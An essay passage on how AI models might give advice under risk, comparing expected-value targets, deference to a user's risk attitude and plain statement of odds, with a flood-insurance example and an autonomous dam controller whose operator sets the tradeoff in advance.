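Suppose a household owns $400,000, including a house worth $300,000. Each year, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood will destroy the house, and insurance costs $450. The expected loss is $300, so a model that maximizes expected money would advise against insurance. But a flood would leave the household with a quarter of what it owns. If the household judges losses by the share of its wealth they take, it should be willing to pay up to about $550. A model that judged losses the same way would recommend the insurance. A model that left the choice to the household would give the odds, the price,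 the expected loss and what the household would have left after a flood.

The case for expected value is strongest when one decision-maker faces many separate risks. A government that always chooses the option with the fewest expected deaths will save more lives over thousands of decisions than one that doesn't. Using expected value as the training target also rules out scope neglect by definition, and a model's answers are easy to check when a question states the odds. But somebody has to decide what to count, since a policy that minimizes deaths may not minimize suffering or cost. A model with this target is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome determines the decision.

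Following the user's attitude to risk allows for reasonable differences over how much to pay for safety, but it is hard to tell an attitude from an error. Someone who doesn't care about a 1 in 100,000 risk may have thought about it carefully or may just have rounded it to zero. A model that adapts to the user in either case will repeat people's scope neglect back to them as personal advice. The user's attitude is also a poor guide when other people bear the risk, since a factory owner who enjoys gambling isn't entitled to gamble with the neighbours' lives.

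When a model states the probabilities and losses behind a judgment, developers can check the probabilities against outcomes, at least for events that happen often enough. They can't use outcomes to check how much a household should fear losing its home. Parulekar and Liu reach a similar conclusion about their own estimates, and suggest that methods that overestimate may suit audits of catastrophic risks but not other uses.

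The objection is that this hands the decision back to people, who are also prone to scope neglect and probability neglect. A model can help by showing several risks side by side and giving the odds in a standard form, but even the choice between "0.001%" and "1 in 100,000" may influence the user. In an emergency, people may have no time to study a list of probabilities and may only need to know whether to leave.

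When a personal decision can wait, a model should probably state the facts by default and give a recommendation if the user asks for one. When the choice puts other people's lives at risk, the number of lives should count regardless of the user's appetite for risk. Neither approach is enough for a model that acts on its own, such as one controlling a dam's gates, because no user is present to make the choice. Its operator has to decide beforehand how many needless releases of water are worth accepting to prevent one failure. That ratio could then be included in the prompt, as in the emergency-care experiment.
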